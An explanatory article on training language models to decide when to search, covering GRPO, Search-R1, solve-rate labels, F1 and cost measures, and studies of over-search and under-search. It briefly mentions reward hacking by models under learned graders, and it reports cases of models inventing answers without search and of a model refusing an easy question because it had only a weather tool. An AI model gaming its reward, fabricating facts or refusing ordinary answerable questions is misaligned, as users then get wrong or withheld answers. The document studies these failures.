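# Training language models to search only when they need to

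## Answering from memory, searching, and training by reward

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Training on very large collections of writing leaves a lot of factual information in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many models can also use a search tool. The model writes a query, and software sends it to a search engine and adds the results to the text from which the model continues. Such a model can answer each question from the information in its weights or search first. Much recent work trains this choice by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question many times and training makes the behaviour behind each attempt more or less likely, depending on the attempt's score.

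The *Web search tool* page of Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs uses the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon and the weather in New York City as examples. Shannon's birth date never changes, so a model can give it from memory (April 30, 1916). It can also search, as in Anthropic's sample response, where it sends the query "claude shannon birth date", gets a Wikipedia page back, and gives the date with a citation. Today's weather came after training ended, but the model can find it with one query. Without a search, it can only say it doesn't have the information or make up a temperature.

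What a model can recall from its weights without looking anything up is its *parametric knowledge* (weights are also known as parameters). An answer from parametric knowledge alone is a *closed-book answer*. A *search call* is one request to a search engine or document retriever, and "retrieval" is another word for search. Looking up Shannon's birthday is *over-search*, because the closed-book answer would have been as good. Making up a temperature is *under-search*: the model answered closed-book when it needed a search. (Anthropic itself lists established facts among the things Claude answers directly. The Shannon sample is there to show what a response looks like, and it's no evidence about how often Claude over-searches.)

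A model's *knowledge boundary* separates the questions it can reliably answer closed-book from those it can't. A model can gain from looking up a fact even when that fact was in its training data. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and, for the larger ones, compared retrieval from unseen documents with retrieval from documents already in the training data. Retrieval from the training documents gave 72–92% of the benefit of retrieval from unseen ones. The only way to find out which facts a model can recall is therefore to test it.

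### What each mistake costs

Over-search costs money and makes the user wait. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, and it also charges for the retrieved text as input, both in the turn when the search runs and in later turns of the conversation. The sample response about Shannon lists 6,039 input tokens for a very short question.

Searching can also make an answer worse. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 8,933 top-ranked results for queries like those of ordinary users and found that 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. They also asked a model 1,000 health questions with and without search. Its yes-or-no position changed with search in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unverified treatment. The rate for everyday health questions is probably lower, because they chose obscure, unsettled questions that were likely to turn up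 poor sources. In a harsher test, they added one fabricated page to genuine results, and GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe response in 90.5% of cases, the worst result of any model. That figure also needs caution, because they kept only test cases that had already worked against another agent.

Searching can also leak private information, because queries go to an outside company. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave models chains of questions that drew on both private company documents and the public web. A second model saw only the web queries and tried to work out the private facts. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote the queries, the second model recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. Training Qwen for success at the task raised the share of chains solved from 48.7% to 59.3%, but it also raised leakage to 51.8%, as web queries per chain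 went from 3.8 to 7.4. Fewer searches would reduce leakage, but the wording of the queries also matters a great deal. Adding a penalty for leaking cut leakage to 6.5%, even though the model still made 5.1 web queries per chain.

A model that searches too little can invent facts. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked a model trained to reason without a search tool for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. The model credited the perfume to Beyoncé and answered "Houston", without indicating that it was guessing. The singer is Britney Spears, and the right answer is McComb, Mississippi.

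### Three kinds of training

Developers first train a model to predict text in general, then adjust its behaviour in further stages. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ones.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses, so teaching it when to search requires examples with search calls at the right moments. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out that good demonstrations are hard to produce in bulk, which is the main practical difficulty. The same set of examples also can't suit models with different knowledge boundaries. A demonstration that looks up a fact may be right for a small model but wasteful for a large one that can recall it.

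In preference training, people, or a stronger model in their place, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can use these choices to train a separate scoring model and then train the language model to get high scores from it, or they can train the language model directly on the pairs.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts. One complete attempt at a question, including any search calls, is a *rollout*. A grader gives each rollout a reward, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It is attractive largely because nobody has to specify when the model should search.

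A reward has to be compared with something before it can guide training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheap way of doing this, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which compares each rollout with other rollouts for the same question. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of rollout i is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

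where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely in future and a negative one makes them less likely. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

Suppose a model tries the Curious question four times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In three rollouts it guesses and gets the answer wrong, and in one it searches and gets it right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each incorrect one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages for the other possible groups are as follows.

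| Correct rollouts out of four | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

(These figures divide by four when computing the standard deviation. Some software divides by three, which would turn 1.73 and −0.58 into 1.5 and −0.5.)

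In the first and last rows, every rollout scores the same, so the formula as written would divide zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026) gives a common safeguard, a small positive floor under the standard deviation. With this floor, every advantage in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward on that question.

With an outcome reward, every token the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage. In the Curious example, the reasoning, the search query and the final answer all get an advantage of 1.73. Training makes the search more likely because the rollout ended well, whether or not the search contributed to that result.

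### Search-R1

Search-R1 is the basic search agent in this field. Jin and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and a short instruction. The model must reason between one pair of tags each time it gets new information. If it finds it lacks some knowledge, it can write a search query between a second pair, and when it needs nothing more, it puts its answer between a third. The instruction includes no guidance on which questions warrant a search.

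Whenever the model finishes a query, the software pauses it, looks the query up in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and inserts the top three passages into the text. The model then continues reasoning and may search again until it gives an answer. Although the instruction allows unlimited searches, the software stops the model after four actions.

The training questions came from two public collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus or penalty for searching. Call penalties, which reduce the reward for each search call, came from other work.

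Jin and colleagues left the retrieved passages out of the training update because the model didn't write them, even though they appear in the middle of its rollout. Including those tokens lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 43.1% to 34.3%.

The default algorithm was PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward instead of using a group average. GRPO, tested with five rollouts per question, learned faster but sometimes collapsed late in training. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, took much the same approach with GRPO and likewise used no worked examples of reasoning.

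The 43.1% is an average over seven question-answering benchmarks. The same model trained by reward without a search tool reached 27.6%, and an untrained version given one batch of retrieved passages with every question reached 30.4%. Search and learning how to use it both improve results substantially on these benchmarks, so a method that cuts search calls indiscriminately would lose much of that gain.

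The number of search calls also rose during training. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, re-tested a published Search-R1 model and found that it searched on every question. The Curious example shows that a model can make extra calls even when a search is plainly needed. The trained model's first search identified Britney Spears, its second found that she came from McComb, Mississippi, and its third looked up the location of McComb, Mississippi. Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the model verifying its answer. They may be right, but the model wrote that it needed to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi was, which looks more like confusion than checking. Either way, the extra call did not reduce its reward.

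### Exact match, judges and reward models

Search-R1 grades answers by *exact match*. A short program extracts the final answer, tidies up the text, and checks whether it is identical to a reference answer. This is fast, takes little compute, and isn't affected by fluent writing, but it is rigid. If the only reference is "McComb, Mississippi", then "McComb" and "McComb, Mississippi, USA" both score zero. Lin and colleagues kept exact match for their reward, but to judge whether a model could already answer a question from memory, they used a looser version that accepted any response containing the reference. That version would accept "McComb, Mississippi, USA".

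An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. It can handle questions that have many acceptable answers. Dong and colleagues had a judge use a checklist to decide whether a response was unsafe, and people agreed with its verdicts over 95% of the time. They told a second judge to rate helpfulness from 1 to 5, based on how useful or plausible the response appeared rather than whether it was accurate. The agreement on safety is reassuring for a yes-or-no question with a specific checklist, but it doesn't show that the much vaguer helpfulness ratings are reliable.

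A *reward model* learns from preferences to score answers, and its scores serve as the training signal. It gets its standards from its training data, whereas a judge gets them from a prompt, but a judge can also supply that training data. Gurung and colleagues found a large judge too expensive to run throughout training, so they collected its verdicts on whether sets of queries leaked private facts and trained a small model to predict them. Their scorer learned from yes-or-no labels rather than preferences, but a reward model trained on a judge's preferences can save money in the same way. Any systematic mistake in the judge's verdicts can pass into the smaller model.

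Most experiments on search decisions score answers by exact match or something close to it, partly because it costs less and partly because researchers distrust learned scorers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which trained a reasoning model with GRPO, avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they are prone to reward hacking, where the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good. Jin and colleagues followed that example.

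Exact match can't grade medical advice or a ten-page research report, because there is no single string to compare the response with. Open-ended training therefore often needs a judge or a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a later stage of DeepSeek-R1's training that added model-based preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. These graders usually evaluate the whole response, including its citations, so they can introduce sourced-answer bias, which is extra credit for looking researched beyond what the answer's quality merits. Exact match scores only the extracted answer, so an experiment that relies on it can't detect that bias or measure its effect on searching.

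## What makes a search necessary and how necessity is measured

A search is necessary if it improves the answer by enough to justify its cost. Checking this means comparing two outcomes for the same question, one with the search and one without. If q is the quality of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, the gain from searching on question x is

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[q \mid x, \text{search}] - \mathbb{E}[q \mid x, \text{closed-book}]$$

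where E stands for the average over many attempts. The search is necessary if Δ(x) is larger than the cost c, measured in the same units as quality. Suppose a search costs one cent and a correct answer is worth 20 cents to the user. Then c is 0.05, ignoring extra tokens and delay. A model that is right 90% of the time from memory and 92% of the time with search gains 0.02, so it should answer from memory. If the two rates are 30% and 80%, it should search. If it gets the question wrong every time either way, the gain is zero and the search is a waste, even though the model doesn't know the answer.

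Most research on search decisions treats a search as unnecessary if the model can answer closed-book and as necessary if it can't. This shortcut measures only the second term of the formula, so it gets the last example wrong.

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures both need and utility. "Need" is poor performance without the search tool, and "utility" is the change in score from using it. The researchers ran each question with the tool switched off, with it compulsory, and with the choice left to the model. Need limits utility, since a model that scores 0.9 from memory can gain at most 0.1, but a model can need the tool and still gain nothing from it. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to describe 500 things that people had mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations, and sorted its factuality scores into low, middle and high bands. Without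 search, 350 answers fell in the low or middle band. Searching moved 154 of these (44%) up a band, left 188 where they were and moved 8 down. Of the 150 answers that scored in the high band without search, 48 (32%) dropped out of it when the model searched.

Both percentages are rough. The middle band runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so an improvement from 0.2 to 0.8 counts as no change. An answer in the top band can only stay there or fall, so some of the 32% is probably noise in the LLM judge's scoring.

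The average effect of searching can also hide large effects on individual questions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the same task without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. Picking the better of the two outcomes for each question would have given 0.94, with searches on only 39% of questions. The 0.94 is an upper bound, because choosing in hindsight also selects lucky scores, but the gain suggests that search helped on some questions and hurt on others.

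Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, found a similar mixture with exact-match grading. GPT-5-mini searched on 607 of 783 questions about fixed facts from before its training cutoff. From memory, it had answered 363 of those 607 incorrectly and 244 correctly. Searching corrected 246 of the incorrect answers and left 117 wrong. It also made 26 of the correct answers wrong.

Search fails more often on harder questions. In *NoteVQA* (2026), a test of questions about images from online communities, a large Qwen model got 129 of 252 items wrong both with and without search. The gain from search also depends on what the search engine returns. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document that supported the correct answer from the results. Models solved an average of 26.1% of questions from memory within four attempts, but only 6.2% with the filtered search. Filtering the results doesn't change closed-book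 scores, so the shortcut, which relies on those scores, would label each question the same way with either search engine.

The shortcut remains in use mainly because it is practical. Need depends only on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the search will return and how well the model will use it. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict both need and utility from the model's internal activations. The classifiers predicted need better than most of the models' own statements did, but couldn't predict utility reliably.

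### Solve-rate labels

Asking a model a question once is a poor test of whether it can answer, because sampled answers vary. The usual method is to sample K closed-book answers, grade each one, and compute the share that are correct. This share is the *solve rate*:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of correct closed-book answers}}{K}$$

A question gets the label "search not needed" if p reaches a threshold ρ, and "search needed" otherwise. Lin and colleagues set ρ at 0.5. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) mapped what several models know across more than 1.5 million test points each, drawing eight answers per question.

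Take K = 8 and ρ = 0.5, so that four correct answers are enough for the label "search not needed". Suppose a model answers the question about the Curious perfume eight times and says "McComb, Mississippi" in three of them. The solve rate is 3/8 = 0.375, and the label is "search needed". One more correct sample would have raised the rate to 4/8 and flipped the label, with no change in the model. If the samples are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of each label.

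| Model's true chance of answering correctly | Chance of the label "search not needed" |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 99% |

A question with a true rate of 0.4 should be labeled "search needed", but with eight samples it gets the opposite label 41% of the time. Using 32 samples and the same threshold reduces this error rate to 16% but takes four times as much sampling. Eight samples are enough for questions whose true rates are far from the threshold.

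How much this matters depends on how many questions lie near the threshold, and there may be few. When Lin and colleagues labelled each question from a single sample, their trained model still reached 35.1% exact match, compared with 36.0% in the main run. They suggest that earlier reinforcement learning had made the model's answers more consistent, which would push most solve rates towards 0 or 1.

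Grading adds errors that more samples can't remove. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, the string-matching grader disagreed with a more flexible judge on 4.6–13.4% of cases, depending on the model and language. In most of these cases, the grader rejected an answer that the judge accepted, so the models appeared to know less than they did. To guard against the opposite error, the grader never accepted a hedged answer or gave credit for a reference answer that already appeared in the question.

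A more basic problem is that no single threshold ρ suits every question. If searching gives the right answer with probability s, the definition above implies that the model should search whenever p is below s − c. With s = 0.8 and c = 0.05, the threshold should be 0.75. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the model would not search on a question it gets right 60% of the time, although searching would raise its accuracy by 20 points. On a very hard question with s = 0.3, the threshold should be 0.25. When Lin and colleagues raised ρ from 0.5 to 0.9, the average number of searches rose from 1.08 to 1.21 and exact match rose slightly, from 36.0% to 36.8%, which fits the idea that 0.5 is too low for some questions.

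Solve rates also need reference answers. *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need them, which is to sample several answers and measure how much they agree. This works on any question, but the answers can agree and still be wrong.

### Search-decision F1

Once each question has a label, researchers can score a model's choices against it. Lin and colleagues use F1, a standard measure for yes-or-no classification, with "search not needed" as the positive class. A true positive (TP) is a question that the model answered closed-book and got right. A false positive (FP) is one that it answered closed-book and got wrong, which is under-search on their labels. A false negative (FN) is a search on a question that it could have answered from memory, or over-search. A true negative (TN) is a search on a question that it couldn't. Then

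$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The labels for this test come from one closed-book answer per question instead of a solve rate. If the model searched, it is prompted again to answer from memory, and that answer is graded. Because the labels depend on what a model knows, the paper warns against comparing F1 between methods that start from different base models.

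These figures are percentages, averaged over seven benchmarks, for two 7-billion-parameter models, Search-R1 and a model trained with reinforcement learning to answer without a search tool.

| | Search-R1 | Trained without search |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book and right (TP) | 0 | 27.6 |
| Closed-book and wrong (FP) | 0 | 72.4 |
| Searched, could have answered (FN) | 27.6 | 0 |
| Searched, couldn't have answered (TN) | 72.4 | 0 |
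| Exact match | 39.4 | 27.6 |
| F1 as published | 0 | 27.6 |
| F1 from the formula | 0 | 43.3 |

Because Search-R1 always searches, all 27.6% of the questions that it could have answered from memory count as over-search.

The published F1 for the model without search doesn't match the formula. Its precision is 27.6% and its recall is 100% because it never searches, so its F1 should be 2 × 0.276 / 1.276 = 0.433, or about 43%. Averaging over benchmarks doesn't explain the difference. In the results for 3-billion-parameter models, the published F1 equals exact match on every benchmark for every method that never searches. On TriviaQA, for example, both are 44.9 for the Qwen model trained without search, but the formula gives 62.0. The published numbers look like precision entered in the F1 column.

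The error makes never searching look worse than it is, but it doesn't change the ranking of AdaSearch, Lin and colleagues' own method. Recalculating F1 for each benchmark raises that 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 23.1 to 36.2, still well below the 54.0 they report for AdaSearch.

Even when calculated correctly, F1 gives no credit for true negatives, so Search-R1 scores zero despite making the right choice, by these labels, on 72.4% of questions. The model that never searches scores 43 but makes the right choice on only 27.6%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of question, gives both models 50%. Lin and colleagues report it as a second measure for the smaller models, and AdaSearch scores highest on that too.

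The labels also don't show whether a search would work. Search-R1 answered 39.4% of questions correctly, while 72.4% were labeled "search needed". Even if every correct answer came from that group, Search-R1's searching failed on 33% of all questions despite the label. F1 counts all of those searches as good decisions. Some may have been, if a better query would have found the answer, but at least 33% of the benchmark tests something other than the gain from searching.

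### Tokens per correctness

F1 doesn't distinguish one search from ten. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, propose a measure of cost called tokens per correctness, or TPC:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum (g + 0.25\,x + 500\,n)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question, g is the number of tokens the model writes, x is the number it reads (including search results) and n is the number of searches. Reading a token counts a quarter as much as writing one, and a search counts as much as writing 500 tokens. A correct response is a right answer to an answerable question or a refusal to answer an unanswerable one. Lower TPC is better.

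Suppose a model reads 100 tokens and writes 100 to answer a question from memory. Each token read counts as 0.25 and each token written as 1, so the total is 125. A search adds 500, so an answer that uses one search, reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 has a total of 500 + 500 + 200 = 1,200. TPC is the total for all questions divided by the number of correct answers. If the model gets six out of ten questions right from memory, its TPC is 1,250 / 6 ≈ 208. If it searches once for every question and gets eight right, its TPC is 12,000 / 8 = 1,500.

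The weight of 500 appears to be a mistake. Xie and colleagues say that it comes from typical prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. Using 8,300 as the weight in the example raises the TPC of searching every time from 1,500 to about 11,300. If price is the standard, their published TPC values therefore understate the cost of searching, although they can still rank systems under the fixed weights.

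TPC also doesn't show on its own whether the searches were worthwhile. Across nine models, search doubled average TPC from 382 to 765 and raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Xie and colleagues treat rising TPC as a sign of over-search even when accuracy rises. But necessary searches also raise TPC whenever the extra correct answers take more tokens each than the earlier ones did. In the example with ten questions, the two extra correct answers took 5,375 tokens each, using the weight of 500. That may be too many for a casual quiz but is trivial for a question about drug interactions, and TPC doesn't account for how much a correct answer is worth or how much harm a wrong one does.

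### Where closed-book accuracy misleads

Facts that changed after training are a problem for any method that relies on the model's apparent confidence. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) used dated records from Wikidata, a public database, to build 3,511 questions about who owns companies and who holds posts such as head of government or football coach. Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique when asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026.

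One study tested whether common signs of uncertainty could identify facts that had changed since each model's knowledge cutoff. The score was the chance that a changed fact looks more uncertain than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Existing methods averaged between 0.49 and 0.56 across six models. In a simulation that checked the most uncertain fifth of answers, selecting them by entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) missed 55% of the outdated ones, compared with about 80% for random checks. A rule based only on how often the fact had changed in the past missed 51%, and a classifier trained on the models' internal activations to detect changed facts missed 37%. All six models had at most 9 billion parameters and cutoffs no later than June 2024, so results may differ for larger or newer models.

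Newer commercial models usually search when a question is about the present. Kale asked four of them 288 questions about current facts that had changed after their training cutoffs, and they searched on about 88–94%. GPT-5-mini searched least often and answered 36 questions from memory. All 36 answers were wrong, because the questions were chosen so that answers from memory would be out of date.

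A solve-rate label handles questions about changing facts correctly if the reference answer is up to date, but often it isn't. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that popular test sets, including Natural Questions, contain outdated answers. A model that repeats the old answer eight times gets a solve rate of 1 and the label "search not needed". Search-R1 and AdaSearch both train on Natural Questions and search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so an outdated answer can match both the reference and the search results. Their experiments therefore can't show whether a model learns to look up facts that change.

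Lucky guesses can also make a model appear to know an answer. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question has a true solve rate of 0.5 and, as the table above shows, a 64% chance of the label "search not needed". Requiring seven correct answers out of eight would cut that to 3.5%. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), six leading models guessed the answers to questions about documents they couldn't see. Chance on yes-or-no and two-option questions accounted for correct answers to only about 3% of the whole test, and the models beat 50% on those questions, so they did know some of the answers. Guessing is therefore a small problem in a mixed test set but a serious one in a set made up of comparison questions. Random guessing would fail the stricter definition of knowledge in *Inside-Out* (2025), which requires the model to rank every correct answer above every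 plausible wrong one, however the question is phrased.

The closed-book solve rate overstates the need for search when a question is unanswerable. Nobody knows who will be president of the United States in 2075, so the solve rate is zero and a search is counted as necessary. But the search can't find the answer, and it may lead the model to invent one. In Xie and colleagues' tests, models correctly declined 54.7% of unanswerable questions without search and 47.7% with it.

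Researchers disagree about how to score this case. Lin and colleagues tested search decisions on "universally unknown" questions from the CoCoNot collection and counted searching as correct, because the model's own knowledge couldn't resolve them. AdaSearch scored 100% and Search-R1 98.5%. Xie and colleagues took some of their unanswerable questions from the same collection and treated searching on them as waste. Under the counterfactual definition they are right about 2075, but a search can be useful when the model isn't sure that a question is unanswerable. An unsolved problem may have been solved since training, and a page confirming that nobody has solved it would support a refusal. When the search results for an unanswerable question contained only evidence of that kind, models declined to answer about 90% of the time or more.

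Finally, some users want a source for a fact that the model can already state correctly. A student who needs a reference for Claude Shannon's birth date in an essay can't use the date alone, and a citation written from memory may point to a page that doesn't exist. Searching won't make the date more correct, so the gain is zero if q measures only correctness, but it is large if q measures how well the answer meets the request. Kale makes the related point that people in scientific, medical and legal work may need to audit what a system retrieved. Xie and colleagues accept that over-search depends on the purpose, and that the idea has less meaning in legal research, where the aim is to find everything relevant.

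This kind of necessity doesn't depend on what the model knows, so no number of closed-book samples can detect it. It also affects how to interpret a judge's preferences. A judge that scores the sourced birth date higher is right if the student asked for a reference, but shows sourced-answer bias if another user asked only for the date and the source adds nothing they can use.

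## Why models search when they already know the answer

Some models almost never over-search, while others search on nearly every question. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions about widely known facts, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Another 200 questions asked about details from news reports of 17 and 18 November 2025. GPT-5-mini searched on only 2 of the 200 well-known facts but on 91.5% of the news questions. Grok 4 Fast did much the same, but its prompt told it to search only for current or obscure information. A mistake in the test code meant that GPT-5-mini never received that instruction.

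Kale tested the same version of GPT-5-mini on fixed facts from before its training cutoff and got a very different result. The model answered about 410 of the 783 questions correctly from memory. When it could search, it searched on 60% of those and 97% of the ones it had got wrong. The other three models in the test also averaged about one search per question. Kale's questions were harder than the general-knowledge ones, and all of them contained a date or other reference to time, which seems to trigger searches. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, GPT-5-mini searched on 98% of news questions that contained a year or a word like "recent", and on 82% of the rest.

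Small open models sometimes search when they don't need to and sometimes fail to search when they do. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tested four of them on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions. They counted a search as unnecessary only if the model had answered the question correctly in all ten closed-book attempts. Agents trained specifically to search make unnecessary searches far more often. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, found that Search-R1 searched on 82.8% of the questions it could answer from memory. Two other agents trained by reinforcement learning, StepSearch and HiPRAG, did so on nearly all of them.

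| Model | Tested by | Searched when it could answer from memory | Searched when it couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, well-known facts and news | Pathirage and Srijomkwan | 1% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, older dated facts | Kale | 60% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | Cheng and colleagues | 18% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | Cheng and colleagues | 34% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cheng and colleagues | 21% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Cheng and colleagues | 17% | 26% |
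| Search-R1 (7B) | Tang and colleagues | 82.8% | not reported |

The tests define "could answer from memory" differently, so small differences between rows mean little. But the four small models clearly have a bigger problem with under-search, failing to search on 57–74% of the questions they couldn't reliably answer.

### What the extra searches cost

Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions ask about the future, contain a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The answerable questions are similar to these in length and subject. Each model answered every question with and without a tool for searching Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. A person checked 100 of its grades on unanswerable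 questions and agreed with 84.

Search improved every model's score on the answerable questions by at least 10 percentage points. The average rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 24.0%. The paper also reports that correct refusals on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, a relative loss of 12.8%. However, the nine published scores without search average 53.6%, so the loss is closer to 6 points than 7. Most of it comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average. For most of these models, search helped on answerable questions much more than it hurt on unanswerable ones.

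To estimate how many searches were wasted, Xie and colleagues took six models' correct responses, cut each search history short at different points, and had the model answer from what remained. The models had made 0.620 searches per question on average, when 0.364 would have been enough, so they searched 70.5% more than necessary. At Anthropic's price of $10 per 1,000 searches, this waste of about one search for every four questions costs around $2.56 per 1,000 questions, plus the charge for reading the results. The estimate leaves out wrong answers, where long and fruitless searches may be more common. It also treats later searches as unnecessary when the model only guessed correctly from a shortened history.

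The evidence that reasoning makes over-search worse is weak. Raising the reasoning effort of o4-mini, an OpenAI model, from low to high nearly tripled its tokens per correctness, from 517 to 1,492. But that measure includes the tokens the model writes while reasoning, so it would rise even if the model made no extra searches. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6% and correct refusals fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, both changes small enough to be chance.

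Conversation history has a clearer effect on refusals than on searching. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same final question after up to eight earlier ones. When the earlier questions were all answerable, the model became less likely to refuse an unanswerable final question as the conversation got longer. When they were all unanswerable, its refusals held steady or rose slightly. Tokens per correctness rose in every case, but this measure also counts the extra text the model reads in a longer conversation.

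### Do tools make easy questions harder?

If models called tools only when they needed them, calls would become rarer as the closed-book solve rate rose. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, using mathematics problems and a tool that runs Python code. They acknowledge that their results may not carry over to factual search, because running a calculation is quite different from looking up a fact.

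They sampled 1,024 answers to each problem without the tool, sorted the problems into 11 bands by solve rate, and then let the model attempt each one eight times with the tool. The number of calls was not consistently related to the solve rate. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem in the top band, where it was right more than 90% of the time without the tool. On problems with a solve rate below 20%, it often made no calls at all.

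Zeng and colleagues also report that tools lower accuracy on easy problems, by an average of 3.3 to 14.5 points depending on the type of model. They used a simpler test on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and counted a problem as easy if the model got at least four out of eight closed-book answers right. The paper describes only one set of these answers, so they seem to have used the same set both to sort the problems and as the baseline.

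That would create some regression to the mean. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem of a certain kind. The problems it happens to solve in at least four of eight attempts go into the easy group, where its average score is 61%. On eight new attempts at the same problems, it would average 50%, which looks like an 11-point drop even though nothing has changed.

The distortion is probably small on GSM8K, because most problems are far from the threshold. GPT-5.2 had 1,260 easy problems and 59 hard ones. Sorting doesn't change the average over all the problems, so if luck raises the easy group's total score, it lowers the hard group's by the same amount. Even if the hard group's average was 20 points too low, the easy group's would be only 20 × 59 / 1,260 = 0.9 points too high, compared with a reported drop of 4.3 points. Gemini 3 had 196 hard problems, so the same assumption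 would explain 3.5 points of its 11.5-point drop.

Combining the two groups removes the problem completely. When the published scores are weighted by group size, overall accuracy is lower with the tool for 13 of the 15 models whose group sizes appear in the paper. GPT-5.2, for example, falls from 95.3% to 91.5%. In the test with 1,024 samples, where luck has a negligible effect on the sorting, Qwen3-8B also did worse with the tool once its solve rate passed about 0.8. Regression to the mean therefore explains only part of the drop, and usually a small part.

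It is less clear that *using* the tool caused the drop. GPT-5.2 made only 0.10 calls per easy problem. For those calls to account for a loss of 4.3 points, more than 40% of them would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model may instead have done worse simply because it had a tool.

Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *When Tools Get in the Way*. They wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects and gave six models a related tool that couldn't answer them. For example, a model might have a tool for looking up the current weather and be asked which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. The models answered 98.2% of questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, since the comparison includes every question.

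Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, but it used the tool on only 7.8% of the questions, so calls could explain at most 7.8 of the 76 points it lost. In one case, it correctly named an anemometer without the tool, but when it had the tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 94.8% to 38.0%, but it called the tool in 76% of trials, so unnecessary calls may explain more of its drop. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were barely affected.

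Telling the models in the prompt that tools are optional and don't limit what they may answer recovered much of the loss. Flash-Lite rose to 64.4% and Llama to 83.6%. However, GPT-OSS 20B then used the tool on only 72.4% of the questions that needed it, down from 94.4%.

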